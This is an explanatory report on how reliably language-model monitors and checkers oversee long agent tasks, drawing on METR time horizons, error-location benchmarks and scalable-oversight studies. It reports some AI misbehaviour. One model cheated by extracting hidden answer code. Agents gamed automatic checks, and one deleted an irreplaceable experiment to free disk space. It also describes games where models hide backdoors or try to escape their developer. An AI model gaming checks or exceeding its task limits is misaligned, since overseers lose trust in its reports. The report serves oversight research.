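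The models in these Checker Jumping tests mostly failed at copying out the board after a move, which a few lines of code would do without error. Researchers already disagreed in 2025 about whether a test should allow such code. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that the drop in the Apple study is an "agentic gap". They say the models could reason about the puzzles but had to carry out their plans in text, when a person would have used a computer.

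Without tools, o4-mini could not solve River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat. In some runs it confidently called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When Khan and colleagues let it write and run Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle, typically with a program that searched the possible positions. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, also solved it with Python.

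Of the two models, only o4-mini solved the river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, which has too many positions for a simple search. GPT-4o came up with a plausible shortcut, ran it in Python and returned an invalid solution without detecting the error. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to moving whole pairs, which works.

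Khan and colleagues overstate this result when they present it as success far beyond the point where models collapsed. The four-person boat makes the puzzle easy, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with 100 pairs showed. The five-pair result is better evidence that tools help, because that puzzle requires search. Both results come from individual interactions, so they don't establish how often a model with Python would succeed.

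Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools bypass what they set out to measure, which is whether a model can understand a problem and follow a long chain of steps. They say a model with Python may only reproduce a standard program from its training data. They see more value in tools when no known program solves the problem. They also ask how a model that can't follow steps reliably by itself could write complex code or coordinate several tools on harder problems.

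The reply is a fair defense of the experiment, but a company choosing a monitor can supply tools and only needs the whole system to work. For that company, GPT-4o's failure with 20 pairs is the more useful warning, because Python ran the plan exactly as written and the plan was wrong. Tools reduce execution errors, but a monitor still has to choose the right check and notice when the result makes no sense.

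### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

The Apple team's doubts about complex code look weaker after 2026. In August of that year, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check line by line. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. A false step could have invalidated everything that depended on it.

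The agents had a published route to follow. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician who had been leading the human effort to formalize the theorem, identifies that route as a 1995 account of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. But nobody gave the agents a list of small steps like the one MAKER needs. They split statements into smaller ones as they went, and a researcher occasionally told them what to do next.

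Although Lean could reject faulty proofs, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which statements depend on which others. Agents could use the graph to find something useful to prove without remembering the whole project.

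By November, newer agents needed less of this help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They organized themselves with a shared database and ordinary programming tools, and their proof was one-seventh as long. However, they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas (smaller supporting results) from the earlier effort.

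The company Axiom Math produced an even longer proof in October. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines.

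The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as significant. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proved it another way. Expert readers had evidently missed these errors, so human checks of very long work can fail too.

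These projects show that systems built on language models can complete tasks with millions of dependent parts, but not that a model could do so alone in one pass. No model had to judge whether the finished proof was right.

### What a proof checker supplies

Lean checks every line of a proof by the same rules, and its accuracy doesn't fall as the proof gets longer. A model's mistake therefore wastes time but doesn't end up in the finished proof.

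A checker also lowers the standard the model must meet, because the right answer only has to turn up once. With voting, it has to be more likely than any wrong answer. If an agent finds a valid proof of a lemma in 1% of its attempts, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and Lean can verify it. A vote among the same attempts could easily settle on a wrong answer, and adding more votes would only reinforce the error.

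This works because mathematicians can state exactly what a correct result is. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the one they meant to prove. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. This was manageable because the statement fits on one line.

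Few oversight questions have an equivalent. A program can verify that a command stayed inside a folder or that new code passes its tests, and a company should probably use a program instead of a model for such checks. But no one has defined, in a form a computer can check, what it means for an agent to do what its client wanted. For example, a client may not decide whether deleting an old database is acceptable until after the agent has deleted it.

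Even Lean isn't infallible. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Training that rewards a model for passing a checker could also reward it for exploiting such a bug. But developers can fix the bug once and then recheck old proofs, which is much easier than finding every kind of case that fools a model.

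The 1,000-agent run needed both kinds of checking. Lean could check whether a proof was valid, but not whether an agent had tried to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in. To catch that, according to Martin, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed each of the team's actions.

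## Do puzzle results predict how agents do on long real tasks?

In the Apple tests, one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. In most jobs, people can correct their mistakes. A programmer who breaks something, for example, usually sees an error message, fixes the line and carries on. The puzzles may therefore understate what agents can do on long tasks, even if they test puzzle-solving fairly.

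They differ from ordinary work in other ways too. The evaluation organization METR runs the best-known tests of long tasks, and these fall somewhere in between:

| | Apple puzzles | METR's tasks | Everyday work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong step | Ruins the answer | The agent can often undo it | Sometimes permanent, such as a deleted database |
| Feedback | None | Error messages and program output | Often late or missing |
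| Tools | None | A computer | Whatever the employer allows |
| Rules | All in the prompt | Mostly in the instructions | Partly unwritten |
| Success | A simulator decides | Usually a program decides | People decide, and may disagree |

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

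1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check any successes that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length t. The curve has the form 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls.
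4. The 50% time horizon is h, the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less time.

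METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the same goes for searching a huge text for a few facts. By this definition, checking 4,000 commands one by one isn't a long task, but working out how an agent got a password might be. Time horizons are therefore more relevant to agents that do investigations than to monitors that read through records.

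### The latest estimates

*METR Benchmarking* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The newsletter quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, and only five of those 31 have times measured on people.

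GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem. On METR's standard setup, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) got wildly different horizons depending on how it scored such attempts, and considers none of them robust:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
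| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a consistent error in them, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time barely changes in any version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

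In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

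### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more on longer tasks. For every minute that a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so the longest task an agent can do at success rate s is:

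t = h × log2(1/s)

This is the formula that Sinha and colleagues use for horizon length, with minutes in place of steps. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it gives an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them ruins the whole task. If so, real work would resemble the puzzles. This explanation fitted METR's 2025 data well, but in February 2026 Ord concluded that it was probably wrong. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who let the failure rate change during a task. The chance of success is then 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is smaller.

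Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and it hardly changed as models improved. Applied to a 16-hour horizon, the two assumptions give these lengths:

| Rate of failure | 99% success | 80% success | 50% success | 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 14 minutes | 5.2 hours | 16 hours | 53 hours |
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 50 seconds | 2.4 hours | 16 hours | 118 hours |

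Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks, and worse on short ones. METR estimates that Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks, which is closer to the second row.

A falling rate could mean that agents get steadier as they go, but it would also appear if tasks of the same length differed greatly in difficulty, with some long tasks suiting the agent and some short ones defeating it. METR has evidence of this from GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The outcome therefore depends more on the task than on luck, and an agent that fails a task will often fail it again.

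### Why oversight may need 99%

A coding agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful, because its owner can run the tests, throw away the failures and try again. A company that has an agent investigate suspicious sessions may have no such test. If the agent completes 80% of 1,000 investigations correctly, 200 are wrong and nobody knows which. At 99%, ten are still wrong. The company could accept a lower success rate if people reviewed the verdicts, but it would need enough reviewers.

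Nobody knows the 99% horizon of any current model. METR doesn't report one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve but calls the figure "deeply uncertain".

Hamilton's curve may be inaccurate at that extreme. Its k for people is about 0.37, so a person with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a second. That seems far too short, and the 50 seconds for agents may be too short as well.

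*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on a smooth curve. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes a human, and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. The 14-minute figure is in the middle of this range. A company that cut half-hour reviews into five-minute ones in the hope of making them much more reliable might gain very little.

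### Recovering from mistakes

METR attributed the growth in horizons up to 2025 mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an agent makes mistakes at a steady rate and repairs a share q of them, only the remaining 1 − q ruin the task. At any given success rate, the agent can then manage tasks 1/(1 − q) times as long as it could without repairs.

At the 56.8% recovery rate in *When to Intervene?*, tasks could be about 2.3 times as long as a puzzle that allows no repairs, but making them 100 times as long would require repairing 99% of mistakes. The 56.8% rate may be too high for agents in general, since it covers only those that had already recovered once.

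An agent has to notice a mistake before it can fix it. A truthful note about an earlier mistake helped the agents that Pakhomov and colleagues tested, but agents don't usually get such notes. A sound step that uses a wrong number, as in LongDS-Bench, produces no error message. Recovery is probably easiest in programming, where broken code tends to fail visibly. By contrast, an investigator who clears the wrong account may see nothing unusual afterward.

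Feedback isn't always enough for models to recover, either. When Su and colleagues had models play Tower of Hanoi with a tool that blocked illegal moves, the models still went in loops. The falling failure rate in METR's data also isn't evidence of recovery, because an agent that repaired a fixed share of its mistakes would fail less often but still at a constant rate.

### Work that people judge

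Agents do worse when success is harder to define. METR found that they struggle more with messy tasks and score substantially lower when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests on a popular coding benchmark, because of poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

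The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around that gap. It is meant to test whether a maintainer would merge a change (accept it into the project). Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers whether the change works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's style.

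Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The next month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in the company's comparison. So a model that can work for many hours still falls well short on changes to existing projects. Some of the lost points may be for style, though, which matters less in an investigation.

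Other tests from November found a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That result is more worrying for oversight, because a monitor does something similar when it judges whether an agent's justification is sound.

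OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents do on work inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Checking a training run is the closest of these to oversight, and a 79% success rate, though good for an assistant, is poor for an overseer whose mistakes no one else would catch.

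Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data shows that METR's measure is badly misleading. Naam estimates that METR's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work, which would be about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from scores on other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. METR's own 80% figure for Mythos Preview was only 3 hours.

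Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may have been impossible, which could matter a great deal. If a fifth of requests can't be done as written, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, however short the tasks were. The gap between tidy tests and real work is probably large, but 133 is a poor estimate of its size.

### Which puzzle findings carry over

The sudden collapse seen in puzzles mostly doesn't appear in METR's data. With k at 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of its tasks would succeed on 35% of tasks twice as long and 6% of tasks ten times as long. By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from solving more than half of its Tower of Hanoi puzzles to almost none when the number of moves doubled.

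However, METR's curve is an average over many kinds of task. An agent could collapse at one hour on one kind and at ten hours on another, and the average would still decline gradually. GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, which is consistent with this. A company's investigator may do the same kind of work every day, so a smooth average is little reassurance that it won't collapse suddenly on that work.

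The puzzle size at which a model fails doesn't predict how it will do on real work, where an agent can write a script instead of listing 255 moves. But the Apple team also found that the number of steps poorly predicts failure, and that holds outside the puzzles. METR (2026) notes that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. On a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a model's success rate did not correlate with a job's price, which should roughly track the hours the job takes.

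Chan observed that Claude would abandon a long procedure and hand in a list it hadn't worked out. Agents have also done something similar on long METR tasks. *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers threw out at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agents had submitted something that passed the automatic check without properly doing the work.

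## Does failing to solve a problem mean failing to check it?

Being unable to solve a problem doesn't always mean being unable to check a solution to it. One argument against model monitors depends on the opposite assumption, because it goes from models' failure on large puzzles to the conclusion that nobody should rely on a model to check long work. Most people can check a finished sudoku much faster than they can fill one in. Computer scientists know the general version as the P-versus-NP question, which is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links one gap between producing and checking to that question, and another to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list.

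Language models show such a gap too, but the evidence is modest. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult math problems, and each agreed with human graders on a larger share of steps than it had got right. But a model that approved every step would agree with the graders on exactly the share it had got right, so a higher share means only that the model flagged more bad steps than good ones.

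*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that problems that are easy to solve are usually easy to verify, and that models tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own reasoning. How closely solving and checking are linked depends on the kind of checking required.

### Three kinds of checking

Suppose a model submits a 255-move solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. A program can check it, and *BeyondBench* (2025) gives one that is 19 lines long. The program checks that each move is legal, then updates the position. At the end, it checks that the tower is complete and that the solution uses the minimum number of moves. The work grows in proportion to the number of moves, so checking 255 takes a tiny fraction of a second.

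A model can easily check one step against a known state, which is the simplest kind of checking. Given the current position and a proposed move in Tower of Hanoi, it only needs to look at the tops of two pegs. The small model in MAKER made about one error in 1,000 on the harder job of choosing the move and writing out the new position.

However, something has to supply the position. A simulator could, but it would already have rejected any illegal move. The solver could also write down the position after every move, so that a checker can take the moves one at a time. If the first position is the correct start, each move leads correctly to the next position, and the last position is the goal, the whole solution is right. Some agent logs allow this kind of checking, for example when the computer prints a list of files after each command.

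If the model has only the list of moves and no tools, it must check by following the whole solution. It doesn't have to choose any moves, but it has to update the position 255 times, just as the solver did. If it misplaces a disk, a legal move will soon look illegal. The smallest disk moves every other turn, so a mistake about that disk would show up almost immediately. A checker that loses track of the position will therefore mostly raise false alarms.

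A checker's catch rate is the share of faulty items it rejects, and its false rejection rate is the share of sound items it rejects. Informedness, or J, measures how well the checker does and equals the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. It is 0 for a checker that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

A checker that updates the position correctly after 99% of moves, and rejects the list as soon as a move looks illegal, would wrongly reject 92% of sound 255-move lists. It would also reject nearly every faulty list, either because it found the bad move or because it had already got the position wrong. Its J would be about 0.08, which is also the chance that a solver with the same step accuracy would complete the puzzle. The assumption is therefore nearly true for this kind of checking. The checker's only advantage is that it may make fewer errors, since it has less to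 do at each step. With 99.9% accuracy per move, its J would be 0.77.

A third kind of checking is judging work for which no test exists, such as whether a research plan is worth a week of computing time. The puzzle results are weak evidence about whether models can do this, because a reviewer may notice a flaw in a plan they could not have written.

### Finding the error in a long record

Several benchmarks since 2025 have tested whether models can find human-labeled mistakes in long records. They mostly test the second kind of checking, with some of the third.

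*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find every faulty section in 1,236 pieces of model-written reasoning about math, programming, science and logic problems. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. DeepSeek R1 did 36% worse on its own reasoning than on other models' reasoning, which fits the tendency to accept familiar-looking mistakes.

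Scores fell noticeably as the reasoning grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. Models trained to score one section at a time were steadier across lengths but scored lower overall.

Agent logs are harder to check. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. The model had to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best methods named the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 14% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

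Models were best at identifying the agent when they read the whole log at once, and usually best at identifying the step when they read one step at a time. On logs of at most ten steps, a model that read everything at once picked the right step about 13% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 19% of the time.

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), models had to find each error in 148 logs and name its type. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 18% on logs of research questions and 5% on logs of software repairs. The software logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't accept them as input.

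Newer models do only slightly better. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook a room's nightly price for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected an unrelated mistake in the budget but kept the wrong room price. On a sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step where the failure began 17% of the time when it read the whole log at once. This rose to 30% with a method that first picks out suspicious steps, then retrieves their original text and checks whether the error came from an earlier instruction.

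These scores look worse than they are, because people also disagree on the answers. When two annotators marked the same run in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The final labels came from a longer review, but a model that did as well as a second annotator might still score only about 40%. A supervisor also often needs only an approximate location. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,423 agent runs. GPT-5.5 found the exact first mistake in 22% of failed coding runs but came within three steps of it in 49%.

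Naming the first error is also a strict test, because the model has to approve every sound step before the error and then reject the faulty one. If it judged each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would find a first error at step 5 about 77% of the time. At the same accuracy per step, it would find one at step 30 only about 21% of the time.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar pattern, but also some real decline. On the longest quarter of runs, models' accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22.

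It is hard to isolate the effect of length in these benchmarks, because long records tend to come from different tasks than short ones. In LongRCA Bench, every method did best on the shortest group of runs, but the best method's score rose from 19% on the second-longest group to 24% on the longest. Tests that keep the error the same and change only the amount of text around it isolate the effect of length better.

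Rahman and colleagues also produced the best evidence that a model can be better at checking than at solving. They trained Scout, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs labeled step by step. Scout located the first mistake in a run better than the much larger models they compared it with. When they had Scout choose the best of an agent's several attempts at the same task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software repairs. A model that small would probably solve few of these tasks by itself.

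The result doesn't quite show that Scout would make a good monitor. Choosing the best of several attempts only requires ranking them, while a monitor usually sees one attempt and must decide whether it is acceptable. Scout's gain was also largest on command-line tasks, which supplied most of its training runs. It raised success by only three points on biology data analysis, which it hadn't seen in training.

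### Telling whether a run failed at all

A supervisor may only need to know that a run went wrong, not where. Rahman and colleagues describe this as a far easier judgment and report F1 scores of up to 88% on computer-use tasks. F1 combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. These scores are misleading because three-quarters of the computer-use runs contained an error, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 86%.

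The published figures are enough to work out the catch rate and false rejection rate for each judge. These are approximate results for four of the six:

| Judge | Task | Catch rate | False rejection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Coding | 82% | 55% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Coding | 62% | 34% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 71% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 32% | 17% | 0.15 |
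| GPT-5.5 | Computer use | 98% | 80% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Computer use | 93% | 58% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Computer use | 97% | 70% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 92% | 51% | 0.41 |

GPT-5.5 caught nearly every failed computer-use run, but it rejected four out of five successful ones. If ten of a company's 1,000 coding runs were bad, Gemini 3 Flash would catch about six of them and wrongly flag about 340 good ones. The newest models may well do better, since all these judges are several months old.

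In 84% of failed runs, the last step was sound on its own, so a monitor that read only the end of the log would usually see nothing wrong.

### Models that write the checking program

A company could have a model write a program to do the checking. The program would do the tracking, as the Tower of Hanoi checker does, and the model would only have to decide what to test. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 222 tasks from existing agent benchmarks. The tasks involved calling software tools correctly, changing records in an app or database, or repairing code.

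Each model received the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, and had to write a program that would pass or fail any solution. Yin and colleagues then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid approaches, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the checker. Their main score, normalized balanced accuracy, is J multiplied by 100.

The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1, with GPT-6 Astra highest. Its programs rejected 95% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67% of the valid ones. Every model's programs rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones, with rates of 79% to 96% for rejecting invalid solutions and 21% to 70% for accepting valid ones. Giving GPT-6 Astra more reasoning effort changed its score by about a point at most.

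Most false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In detailed records for nine of the models, these programs produced 88% to 96% of the explicit rejections of valid solutions. In a separate set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of its 222 programs, or about a third, rejected every solution and were therefore useless. The others must have wrongly rejected only a few percent of the valid solutions they checked, so most of them worked well.

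One of the useless programs was for a bank's customer-service task, in which an agent had to submit a credit card application and record why the customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra listed the tools an agent could use but left out a permitted tool for looking up the customer's past disputes. All nine hidden valid solutions used that tool, so the program rejected them. The model had tested the program on a solution of its own that didn't use the tool. That test also failed, for a different reason, but the model submitted the program anyway.

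This example shows why checking can be harder than solving. A solver needs only one valid solution, but a checker must accept every valid one, including those the checker's author would never have thought of. A model could therefore be good at a task and still misjudge another agent's way of doing it.

A company could easily catch the worst of these programs by running one solution it knows to be good. That test would catch a program that rejects everything but not one that accepts only the expected solution, so the company would also need to try some valid alternatives. Yin and colleagues recommend both kinds of test but haven't measured how much they help.

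Programs written by people also have faults. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and discarded 45 because of defects in the original benchmarks. In 35 of those, the checker counted skipped tests as passed.

A program can also approve a result without detecting what the agent did to get it. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room. It then finished its task, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. They found 65 unsafe actions in their collection of runs, and a simple search for suspicious commands missed 77% of them. Catching the rest required reading the log and judging whether each action was reasonable.

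### When the overseen system is more capable

That judgment is harder if the system under review is trying to hide something, and harder still if it is more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between language models:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
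- In Debate, a judge hears two debaters argue opposite answers to a question and picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw that another model may have put in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping its developer.

Engels and colleagues rated the models with the Elo system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win ten games for every one they lose. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They then compared these with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, a rough measure of general ability based on people's votes for the better of two answers.

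From the resulting trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the gap widens. They assume that the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one, whenever that improves its chances. Debate's higher figure of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

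The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from straight lines fitted to the ratings, and because the games are much simpler than real oversight. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest reviewers. More capable attackers produced more working backdoors, but these were no better hidden.

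The trends are more informative than the percentages. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent, while in Backdoor Code it helped the attacker more. Whether a monitor can judge this sort of work therefore depends on the task and on how capable the monitor is relative to the system it watches, and the number of disks at which it fails Tower of Hanoi doesn't measure either.

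## How model monitors do as the material under review gets longer

Long records tend to differ from short ones in more than length. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) controlled for this in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* by showing monitors the same mistake with more or fewer of an agent's planned actions in view. The monitors had to approve or reject the plan before the agent acted. The mistakes were ordinary errors in shopping and app tasks, not sabotage.

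A company has a reason to prefer long reviews because they use fewer tokens per action. In this study, each call to a monitor used about 655 tokens regardless of how much it reviewed, plus about 135 for each action. Reviewing eight actions at a time instead of two would use about 246 fewer tokens per action.

### Twin plans

The researchers built each test in three steps:

1. They took a correct plan for a simulated task. In the retail tasks, an agent handles customers' exchanges, returns and cancellations. In the app tasks, it works across several apps.
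2. They made a twin of the plan with one wrong action. Half of the wrong actions had a wrong detail, such as exchanging an item for a version the customer hadn't asked for. Others made a change nobody had requested or touched another customer's order. The researchers ran every wrong action on a copy of the database to confirm that the software would accept it.
3. They showed the monitor each twin separately, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 actions in view. The last action in view was always the one that differed between the twins.

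Six models served as monitors. The main one was Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the best was Claude Opus 4.8. In the retail tasks they did as follows:

| Actions in view | Llama catch rate | Llama false rejection rate | Llama J | Opus catch rate | Opus false rejection rate | Opus J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 0.35 | 99% | 3% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 0.60 | 100% | 19% | 0.81 |
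| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.35 | 100% | 32% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 0.11 | 100% | 74% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

All six monitors did best with one or two actions in view, in both kinds of task. Scores fell less sharply with more actions in the app tasks, where Opus's score dropped from 0.66 with one action to 0.29 with eight, and Llama's from 0.50 to 0.19.

Llama did better when reviewing two retail actions than when reviewing one. On single actions it often invented discrepancies, and it once rejected an exchange by claiming that the items didn't match, though the two lists were identical. Han and colleagues think the extra step of context fixed this. But their explanation is doubtful, because adding meaningless filler text to single actions lowered the false rejection rate almost as much, to 23%.

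### Why the catch rate misleads

Llama caught 77% of the faulty plans at first and 97% as it saw more, but a company that tracked only the catch rate could not tell whether it had become a better monitor. A monitor that rejected every plan would catch all the faulty ones. Its informedness (J), which is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, would be zero because it would also reject all the sound plans.

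Suppose a company has Opus review 1,000 retail plans, 10 of them faulty. At the rates in the table, it would catch all or nearly all of the faulty ones at every length, but the false alarms would differ enormously:

| Actions in view | Sound plans wrongly rejected, of 990 | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 24% |
| 2 | 192 | 5% |
| 3 | 320 | 3% |
| 5 | 735 | 1% |
| 8 | 990 | 1% |

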